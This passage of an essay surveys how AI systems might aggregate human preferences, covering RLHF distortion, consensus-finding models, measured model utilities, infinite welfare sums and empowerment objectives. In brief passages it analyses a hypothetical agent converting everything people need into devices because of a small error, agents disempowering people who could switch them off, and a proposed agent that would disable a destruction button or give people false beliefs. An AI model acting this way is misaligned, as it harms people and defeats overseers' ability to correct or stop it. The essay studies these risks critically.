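With the penalty, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. Gölz and colleagues prove this with a construction that we can illustrate with numbers. Suppose 96 per cent of users give responses a, b and c utilities of 0.22, 0 and 1, and 4 per cent give them 0, 1 and 0. Nearly all comparisons involve c, and almost everyone prefers it. But b beats c slightly more often than a does, because 4 per cent of users strongly prefer b, so b scores higher than a. If the starting model almost never produces c, the penalty can prevent training from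 making c common, and training then favours b over a. This gives an average utility of about 0.04 instead of 0.21. If developers don't choose the two responses in each pair independently, the distortion can be arbitrarily large.

This proof depends on the mismatch between the pairs people compare and the responses the model can produce. Developers often ask people to compare responses their own model has written, which should make the mismatch smaller. Gölz and colleagues don't know how bad the worst case is when there is no mismatch.

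An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a score. It looks for a way of responding that people prefer, at least half the time, to any other way the penalty allows. In the table of five people, it would choose A. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, it gives each of them some of the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that it achieves the lowest possible distortion, with or without the penalty, because it has to do well against every alternative, including the one with the highest average utility. But it would still drop the reply about the Pell Grant, because most students prefer the other one. With a distortion of 2.34, average utility can still be less than half of what was possible.

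Asking people for slightly more information could help. With only one comparison from each person, developers can't distinguish a population of indifferent people from one split into halves with strong, opposing preferences, since both produce an even split. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough, under fairly mild conditions, to work out how preferences are distributed. Developers could then choose any welfare function. Asking people for the best of three responses, or recording how long they take to choose, can also reveal more.

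Reward models can also represent disagreement between annotators instead of averaging it away. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to give each response a range of possible scores. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, with no labels showing which criterion was used. Differences between responses explained 53% of the variation in scores on the combined data, compared with 89% on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, so the model had detected that the annotators' criteria differed.

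They then penalised responses with widely spread scores. A standard reward model scored the harmful response higher on 25 per cent of "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Their best version with the penalty did so on 13 per cent, and its accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower. If the spread came from differences between people, the same penalty would lower the score of any response they strongly disagreed about, including one that helped a minority a great deal.

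### Systems with an explicit welfare function

A few systems predict each person's approval separately and then combine the predictions by a stated rule. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues built one to help small groups find common positions. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, who wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model with 70 billion parameters took a group's opinions as input and generated 16 candidate statements. A reward model then predicted how much each member would agree with each statement, based on that member's written opinion.

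The system chose the statement with the highest value of

$$W_\alpha = \Big(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)},$$

where $u_i$ is the predicted agreement of person $i$. When $\alpha$ is 0, this is the ordinary average. As $\alpha$ grows, it gives more weight to the people who agree least, until only the lowest prediction matters, as under the minimum rule that Hibbard rejected.

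Statements from the version that used the average won more than 70 per cent of comparisons with those of models that had only received instructions or examples. People also preferred its best statement to the best opinion from another member of their group 65 per cent of the time, although those members hadn't been trying to write a consensus. When a group started out divided, the system found a statement that every member at least somewhat agreed with in 41 per cent of cases. It also seemed to use the opinions it received, since people whose opinions the researchers had secretly left out rated the statements about half a point lower on a seven-point scale.

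Choosing statements by predicted welfare accounted for only part of this success. In a statistical model of people's ratings, its effect was 0.12, compared with 0.40 for the earlier training on good statements. The experiment also showed no reliable difference between choosing by average welfare and choosing by rules that favour dissenters. Bakker and colleagues suggest that statements chosen by the average already took minority views into account. If no candidate statement pleases most people at one person's expense, the rules will tend to pick the same one, so this result doesn't show that the choice of welfare function is unimportant elsewhere.

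This system comes closer than RLHF to the global welfare function because it lists people, predicts a value for each, and weights them equally. Bakker and colleagues assume that the predictions are comparable between people. But agreeing with a statement about speed limits is different from benefiting from the limits, and the group didn't include the children who cross the road.

A later system of this kind, the Habermas Machine, also uses one model to write statements and another to predict who will endorse them. It revises the statements in response to participants' criticisms. *Habermolt* (2026) reports that people in a large British study rated its statements above those of human mediators, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) says over 56 per cent preferred them. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), the system looks for common ground,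 meaning claims that people accept for the sake of the conversation without necessarily believing them deeply. Someone can accept such a claim and still want something else, so adding up endorsements doesn't necessarily add up preferences.

Some researchers doubt that a group should end up with a single answer. Fish and colleagues developed methods for choosing several statements that represent opinions in proportion to their support. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that adapt a shared model to each user, based on a handful of that user's preferences. This avoids combining different people's preferences when a response, such as an essay plan, affects only the person who asked for it, but decisions that apply to everyone, such as speed limits, are harder to personalise.

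### Utilities fitted to a model's own choices

After this training, a language model may have something like preferences of its own. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure them in *Utility Engineering*. They described outcomes in short sentences, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions with the options swapped, so that a habit of answering "A" would count as indifference.

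To turn the answers into numbers, they gave each outcome $x$ a utility that varies randomly around a mean $\mu(x)$ with variance $s^2(x)$. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x) - \mu(y)}{\sqrt{s^2(x) + s^2(y)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose $x$ 84 per cent of the time. If one set of means and variances predicts most of the answers, the model's choices are coherent.

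More capable models were more coherent. The models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, had a correlation of −0.77 with the error of their fitted utilities. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences and clearer preferences between more pairs of outcomes. They valued lotteries at close to the average utility of their outcomes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires. In open-ended decisions, they consistently picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so these figures don't describe the strongest current systems.

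Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models and go beyond repeating biases in the training data. Coherent answers alone don't establish this, since a model that consistently imitated a typical person would also be coherent. A model asked about receiving a parrot, for example, may answer as a person would, because it's unclear what receiving one would mean for a language model. The results on open-ended decisions are better evidence because they concern how the models use their rankings, though imitation could explain those choices too. Fitting the utilities also requires assuming that a model tends to choose what it prefers, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't confirm this kind of assumption.

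The best-known results are exchange rates between lives. Mazeika and colleagues report that models would trade two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania, and valued the well-being of AI systems above that of some humans. A model that made decisions with these utilities would apply a welfare function with unequal weights that nobody deliberately chose.

An exchange rate between lives can exaggerate how unequally a model weights them. Suppose a model assigns a utility of 1 to saving one Norwegian, 1.1 to saving two Norwegians, and 1.1 to saving one Tanzanian. It would then trade two Norwegian lives for one Tanzanian life, although its utilities for saving one Norwegian and one Tanzanian differ by only 10 per cent. Most of the apparent inequality arises because saving the second Norwegian adds only 0.1. That would be alarming for a different reason, since a utilitarian sum would count both lives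 in full. The models could also indicate that two options were equally good only by answering inconsistently.

Mazeika and colleagues also tried to give a model better utilities by retraining it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to new situations. The experiment suggests developers can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen welfare function. Real citizens might choose a different function, and developers would still have to decide who sits in the assembly and how to combine its members' views.

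A sentence such as "You receive $5,000" also leaves almost everything else about the world unspecified. At best, its fitted utility is an average over the histories the model considers likely given that sentence. We can't infer from the separate utilities of two sentences how the model values a history in which both are true. For example, someone may want either of two jobs but dread having both. To predict which histories a model would try to bring about, researchers would have to test combinations of events, and the number of combinations doubles with each event they add.

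## Using the sum as a goal for large-scale optimisation

Suppose somebody had filled in all four blanks of the global welfare function and wanted to give it to a powerful AI agent, or use it to plan a society's future. They would need to know whether the function gives every history a value, and what the highest-valued histories would be like.

### Whether the total exists

Nobody could compute Oesterheld's formula, which adds up the inferred preferences of every physical structure at every time step. An endless world contains infinitely many regions and time steps. The simplicity prior is a separate obstacle, because measuring how simple a utility function is requires finding the shortest program that computes it. We would have to know what every shorter program does, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can tell which.

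The prior also excludes some ordinary wishes. Suppose Ann wants tigers never to die out. A program that scored endless histories by this wish would have to check every step, so it could never confirm that the tigers had survived. No program computes this utility function, so the prior assigns it probability zero. A program could compute a substitute in which extinction at step $t$ lowers utility by $2^{-t}$, but extinction at step 100 would then hardly matter.

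Even without these obstacles, the total may be infinite. Suppose the welfare of all structures adds up to 0.5 at every step of one history and 0.33 at every step of another, and both go on for ever. Both totals are infinite, so comparing them can't show that the first history is better. Oesterheld suggests comparing the two series term by term instead. If $W_i(h)$ is the welfare of all structures at step $i$, then $h$ is better than $h'$ when

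$$\sum_i \big(W_i(h) - W_i(h')\big) > 0.$$

In the example, the first history is ahead by 17 after 100 steps and by 170 after 1,000, and its lead keeps growing. The comparison therefore correctly ranks it higher.

This repair doesn't always work. One example is an endless row of towns. The table shows how much better or worse off each town is in one history than in another, and the pattern continues for ever.

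| | Town 1 | Town 2 | Town 3 | Town 4 | Whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 2 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Year 3 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Year 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| All years | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

If we add up each year first, every year comes to 0 and the histories are equally good. If we add up each town first, town 1 comes to 1, every other town comes to 0, and the first history is better. Oesterheld's formula adds up each time step first, so the two histories would tie. But each step of an endless world also contains infinitely many regions, and he doesn't specify an order for adding those up. He points out that reordering some infinite series can give them any value, so the choice of order could reverse a ranking. If no comparison is possible, he would call the two histories incomparable or about equally good.

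Endless histories also make a planner extremely patient. A plan that lowers welfare by a million in the next century and raises it by 0.001 per step for ever has a net gain after a billion steps. Discounting avoids this by giving later steps less weight. If each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, the totals in the first example are 50 and 33. But then a person living 500 steps from now counts less than a hundredth as much as someone alive today, and nothing in that person's preferences justifies this.

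### Estimating the total by sampling

An agent could try to estimate the sum by picking structures at random, calculating the welfare of each and scaling up the result. For any finite part of a history, such estimates are right on average. A modest sample is enough to estimate preferences that many structures share well, but it can easily miss strong preferences that only a few have.

Suppose a region contains 10 million structures, and 100 of them are human brains. A plan would reduce the total by 1,000 for each brain and increase it by 0.005 for every other structure, so overall it would lower the total by about 50,000. But 99 per cent of samples of 1,000 structures would contain no brains, and from any of those samples the agent would estimate that the plan raises the total by 50,000. Sampling brains more often would solve this problem, but the agent would then need a list of the structures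 that are likely to matter, which Oesterheld wanted to avoid.

The agent would also have to limit the length of the utility functions it considers. A person's preferences probably take far longer to describe than a thermostat's, so a tight limit would exclude people's preferences first. Sampling doesn't make an infinite total finite either. It is impossible to sample from an infinite series of steps with equal probability for each step, and giving some steps a higher probability amounts to discounting the others. If the agent corrects for the unequal probabilities, the total is infinite again.

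Random errors matter more when an agent uses the estimates to choose. Suppose 1,000 histories are equally good, and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the history that looks best will be overestimated by about 3.2. With a million histories, the average overestimate is about 4.9. As the agent searches through more histories, its choice depends more on errors in the estimates.

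### How a small error becomes a large one

A consistent error in the function can do even more damage. Suppose each of 8 billion people has a welfare of 0.8, for a total of 6.4 billion. There are also 10 billion simple electronic devices with no preferences, but a slight error in the preference extraction gives each one a welfare of 0.000002 instead of 0. The devices add 20,000 to the total, an error of about 0.0003 per cent, so anyone who tested the function on ordinary histories would conclude that it worked.

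Suppose an agent that can rearrange matter as it likes is given this function, and the resources that support one person could make a million devices. One person adds 0.8 to the total and a million devices add 2, so the agent turns everything people need into devices. It expects the total to rise from 6.4 billion to 16 billion, but the true total falls to zero. The earlier worry was that trivial systems already exist in huge numbers, whereas here the agent manufactures them because of a tiny error.

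Errors in the weights can also lead to extreme results. If Ann and Ben each get one unit of utility from each unit of resources, and Ann's weight is 1 per cent too high, the sum is highest when she gets everything.

Some errors are less dangerous than this. Suppose a person with $r$ units of resources has a welfare of $r/(1+r)$, so that each extra unit helps less than the last. An agent has a fixed supply of resources and can create any number of people. The true zero level, above which a life is worth adding, is 0.25.

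| Zero level the agent uses | People per unit of resources | Welfare of each person | True value per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.16 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.225 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Setting the zero level at 0.16 loses only a tenth of the achievable value, because the best plan changes gradually. At 0.04, the agent fills the world with people whose lives fall below the true threshold. In the device example, by contrast, a millionfold difference in cost let the agent exploit a tiny error without limit.

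Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reward hacking, harmful side effects and wrongly specified objectives repeat objections that philosophers raised to utilitarianism long before anyone built AI systems. She mainly criticises reinforcement learning, which she compares to choosing each act for the pleasure it will bring. An agent with a utility function over histories has no reward signal to manipulate, but it still depends on its designers' definition of what is good.

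### Keeping the agent uncertain

The usual reply is that the agent should remain uncertain among several candidate functions, as Dewey's value learner does, and consult people before doing anything drastic.

Uncertainty alone may not stop the agent from converting everything. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the devices have a welfare of 0.000002 and that they have none. The expected value of converting everything is then 8 billion, which still exceeds the 6.4 billion from leaving people alone. If the agent first consulted someone who knows the answer, it would convert everything in half the cases and leave people alone in the other half. The average would be 11.2 billion, so an agent that follows Dewey's rule would ask.

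This works only if the truth is among the possibilities the agent considers and somebody can tell it which one is right. People may not know whether a device has preferences. The agent must also be unable to influence their answers, which Armstrong's conditions were meant to guarantee.

A more cautious agent could stop choosing by averages. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley suggests taking the action most likely to be best if its probability of being best exceeds the next action's by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. With a margin of 20 percentage points, an agent would act if the probabilities were 70% and 30%, but ask if they were 55% and 45%. It would ask in the device example. But Eckersley warns that human feedback has limits, since people often miss important principles and too readily accept recommendations from decision-support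 software.

### Decisions that designers can't delegate

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers can't avoid ethical decisions by telling an AI system to find out what society wants, because society has no single aggregate view. Designers have to decide whose views count (standing), how to identify those views (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). They can't leave these decisions to the system, because the decisions determine how it would work out the answer. Baum compares this to women gaining the vote in the United States, which men had to approve because only men could vote.

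His main example is a self-driving car that can travel faster or use less energy. One study found that the car's programming could change its energy efficiency by 13 per cent, which would matter greatly across a worldwide fleet. If the car learns only from its passengers, people who breathe the polluted air have no say. The results also depend on how the car measures values, because an environmentalist who drives fast would seem to favour speed in her driving and saving energy in her answers to a questionnaire. If the car updates its values after every trip, people who travel most have the most influence.

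We have to make these same decisions to complete the welfare function, so a defender of the function can accept Baum's argument. Baum himself says that designers who build in a fixed ethical view face similar decisions, such as whether to count future generations. His argument refutes the claim that adding up preferences is neutral, but it gives no reason to think any other approach is neutral. With an explicit formula, critics can at least see which decisions the designers made.

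### Principles that can't all hold

Eckersley objects that no function that ranks all outcomes can satisfy our strongest intuitions about populations. He relies on impossibility theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. We can illustrate one of them with four populations, using numbers for how well people's lives go.

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 90 |
| A+ | The same million at 91, and 1 billion more at 1 |
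| B | All 1.001 billion at 2 |
| Z | All 1.001 billion at 3 |

A+ seems at least as good as A, because the original people gain and the new lives are worth living. B seems at least as good as A+, because everyone in B is equally well off and nearly everyone is better off than in A+. Z is clearly better than B. These three judgements imply that Z is better than A, yet many people think that A, a world of excellent lives, is at least as good as any world of lives barely worth living.

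Eckersley concludes that AI systems that make high-stakes decisions should have uncertain objectives. One option is a ranking that leaves some comparisons undecided. He proves that at least two of the four judgements must then be undecided, because any three would settle the fourth. The other option is to give each judgement a probability. The four can't all be true, so their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1, which means at least one judgement has at least a 25 per cent chance of being false. In general, if $k$ judgements form such a circle, at least one has at least a $1/k$ chance of being false.

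The obvious way to defend a single function is to reject one of the judgements. Using the plain sum means rejecting the last one, because Z has a total of about 3 billion and A has only 90 million. Using a critical-level view that subtracts 5 from each person's welfare means rejecting the first, because each of the billion extra people in A+ lowers the total by 4. Some philosophers have argued for accepting the plain sum's conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of these answers into an AI system while people disagree so widely. This seems right for a system that decides how many people will exist, but the objection doesn't apply to a function that only compares histories with the same people in them.

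Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower others, while agents with uncertain objectives will try to disempower only those who probably threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture. The second seems too reassuring, since people who can switch an agent off threaten nearly every objective it might have. An agent that averages over several utility functions, as Dewey's does, also still has a single function to maximise.

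### Several objectives and negotiated standards

Another response, favoured by Peter Vamplew and colleagues among others, is to give AI systems several separate objectives instead of one. Eckersley supports this by arguing that some goals have no sensible exchange rate. Suppose we value both total and average welfare, and multiply the average by 8 billion so that both count equally for a population of that size. If the population grew to 8 trillion, a general rise in welfare would add a thousand times as much through the total as through the average, so the average would hardly affect the result.

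People also have values they refuse to trade off against others. In one of Baum's examples, one person believes nobody may ever cause excessive pollution, and another believes nobody may ever restrict how people drive. If both views have infinite strength, an agent can't add them up. Roff suggests constraints on what AI systems may do, which wouldn't require weighing every value against every other.

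Defenders of a single function can reply that the agent still has to choose when its objectives conflict. If its choices satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, one utility function can describe them, even if the designers specified several objectives. If the agent never accepts a loss on one objective for a gain on another, it must give up any amount of the second to avoid even a one-in-a-billion risk to the first. Separate objectives may still be useful because they let people see what a plan would sacrifice, which a single total hides.

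*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* goes further and rejects the idea that AI systems should aim to satisfy people's preferences at all. It argues that each system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. Different AI systems could then serve different ends under standards that promote mutual benefit and limit harm.

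For a system with a defined job, such as helping a doctor, a negotiated standard seems better than the goal of maximising a sum over world histories. It is less helpful for deciding how much a country should save for people who haven't been born, because they can't negotiate. The negotiators also need some way to judge which standard is better. Following Bales's distinction, a preference utilitarian could use the sum to judge standards without making it the goal of any AI system.

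### What people would want on reflection

Coherent extrapolated volition, which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, would have an AI act on people's idealised wishes. It mainly concerns which preferences to use, and the AI still has to combine them, so it isn't really an alternative to adding up preferences. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a mild, confused preference of 60 per cent, so he also needs a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences.

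The proposal's main attraction, as with Harsanyi's true preferences, is that it could remove people's mistakes and inconsistencies. It would also reduce the influence of the programmers, who in Yudkowsky's view deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

Baum doubts that reflection always improves people's values. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful thought that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum assumes that Benatar didn't want this before he studied the question. The example shows that designers can't take improvement for granted, though one case doesn't show what usually happens. Designers also have to decide how people would reflect. Yudkowsky imagines people who "had grown up farther together" and hopes this would make them kinder, but Baum points out that groups can also conform and favour their own members.

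Extrapolation also makes preference extraction harder. An AI would have to find out what Ann wants now, then predict what a wiser Ann would want, and nobody could check the prediction by asking her.

### Giving people power instead

A different approach avoids people's actual preferences altogether. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI agent that increases people's ability to achieve whatever goals they might have. For each possible goal $g$, the agent estimates the probability $p_g$ that a person would achieve it if she tried. With the authors' preferred settings, her power in bits is

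$$I = \log_2 \sum_g p_g^2.$$

If Ann can choose between two certain outcomes, her power is 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible outcomes, she can reach any of four goals with a probability of one half, but her power is 0 bits because squaring the probabilities favours reliable options.

Adding up every possible utility function failed earlier because each function and its opposite cancelled out. Power avoids this because it is calculated by taking each goal in turn and assuming the person is pursuing it. If Ann controls a light switch, she can have the light on or off, whichever she wants, so her power is 1 bit. If a timer controls the light, only one of those goals can succeed, so her power is 0.

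To compare whole populations, Heitzig and Potham use a score that, at any one moment, ranks outcomes in the same order as

$$-\sum_n 2^{-I_n}.$$

This strongly protects people with little power. Taking away Ann's last choice between two options lowers the score by 0.5. Ben has 1 bit, so even giving him unlimited power would raise the score by less than 0.5. But the agent could still take away Ann's last choice if this raised two other people from 1 bit to more than 2 bits each.

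Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from part of the grid. In all five training runs, the agent learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although it never knew where the person wanted to go. The result is encouraging, but the experiment involved only one person, so it didn't test how the agent would divide power between people.

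In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) let the agent sometimes choose a lower-scoring action, because the measure almost certainly leaves out important aspects of power. They make the probability of each action proportional to $2^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is its estimated value in bits. If $\beta$ is 5 and there are two actions, the agent picks one that looks 0.1 bits better only 59 per cent of the time, and one that looks 2 bits better more than 99.9 per cent of the time. This limits the damage from small errors, but hardly helps when an error makes a terrible plan look much better than the rest.

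The approach has other drawbacks. Ann might be happy with a timer that turns the light on every evening, but the agent would still value giving her a switch, because it weighs goals she would hate as heavily as goals she has. Heitzig and Potham also predict that the agent would often let people pause it but would usually disable a button that destroyed it, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. It might also give people false beliefs about each other if this helped them achieve their goals.

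It doesn't avoid every problem of preference extraction either. To estimate $p_g$, the agent needs a model of how people act when they have a given goal. This model is the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, and behaviour alone can't identify it. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that deciding who counts as human could also be difficult.

Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the agent gradually learns which goals people probably have and gives those more weight. The faster the agent learned, the more it would behave like an assistant and the fewer options it would keep open. This seems more promising than either extreme because it would let Ann keep her timer without assuming that she will always want it.

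### More modest uses

The global welfare function can be useful even if no agent has it as a goal, for example in criticising other proposals. A formula meant to represent everyone's interests has to specify who counts and how to compare their interests. Critics can test it on simple cases, such as whether it assigns a higher value to a world where people are replaced with others who are easier to satisfy. Oesterheld expects that researchers could learn a lot even from the shortcomings of his formula, because it is simple and its derivation is plausible.

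Simulating small worlds would reveal some of those shortcomings. A world of 16 cells has 65,535 non-empty regions. Checking every region over 100 steps with 1,000 candidate utility functions gives about 6.6 billion terms, which an ordinary computer can add up. Researchers could see whether trivial systems dominate the total and how the result changes with the prior. However, they would have to replace the simplicity prior with something computable, and 16 cells are too few to contain anything like a person. A world of 100 cells already has more than $10^{30}$ regions, so larger tests would need approximations, which could introduce the sampling errors described above.

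The function could also inform planning. Governments already use narrower measures of this kind. As Eckersley notes, the US Environmental Protection Agency values risks to life by what people would pay to avoid similar risks, and Britain's National Health Service counts years of life weighted by their quality. A planner could calculate each plan's total under several weights, zero levels and discount rates, and check whether the same plan scores highest each time.

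Suppose a road scheme brings a benefit of 100 now and costs later generations 4 a year for ever. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the future costs are worth 80 today, so the scheme is worthwhile. At 3 per cent, they are worth about 133, which is more than the benefit. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which people's measured discount rates ranged from −6 per cent to infinity, so the choice of study could decide whether the road goes ahead. A planner who reported both results would show the public that they disagree about the discount rate, and would leave the decision to them.
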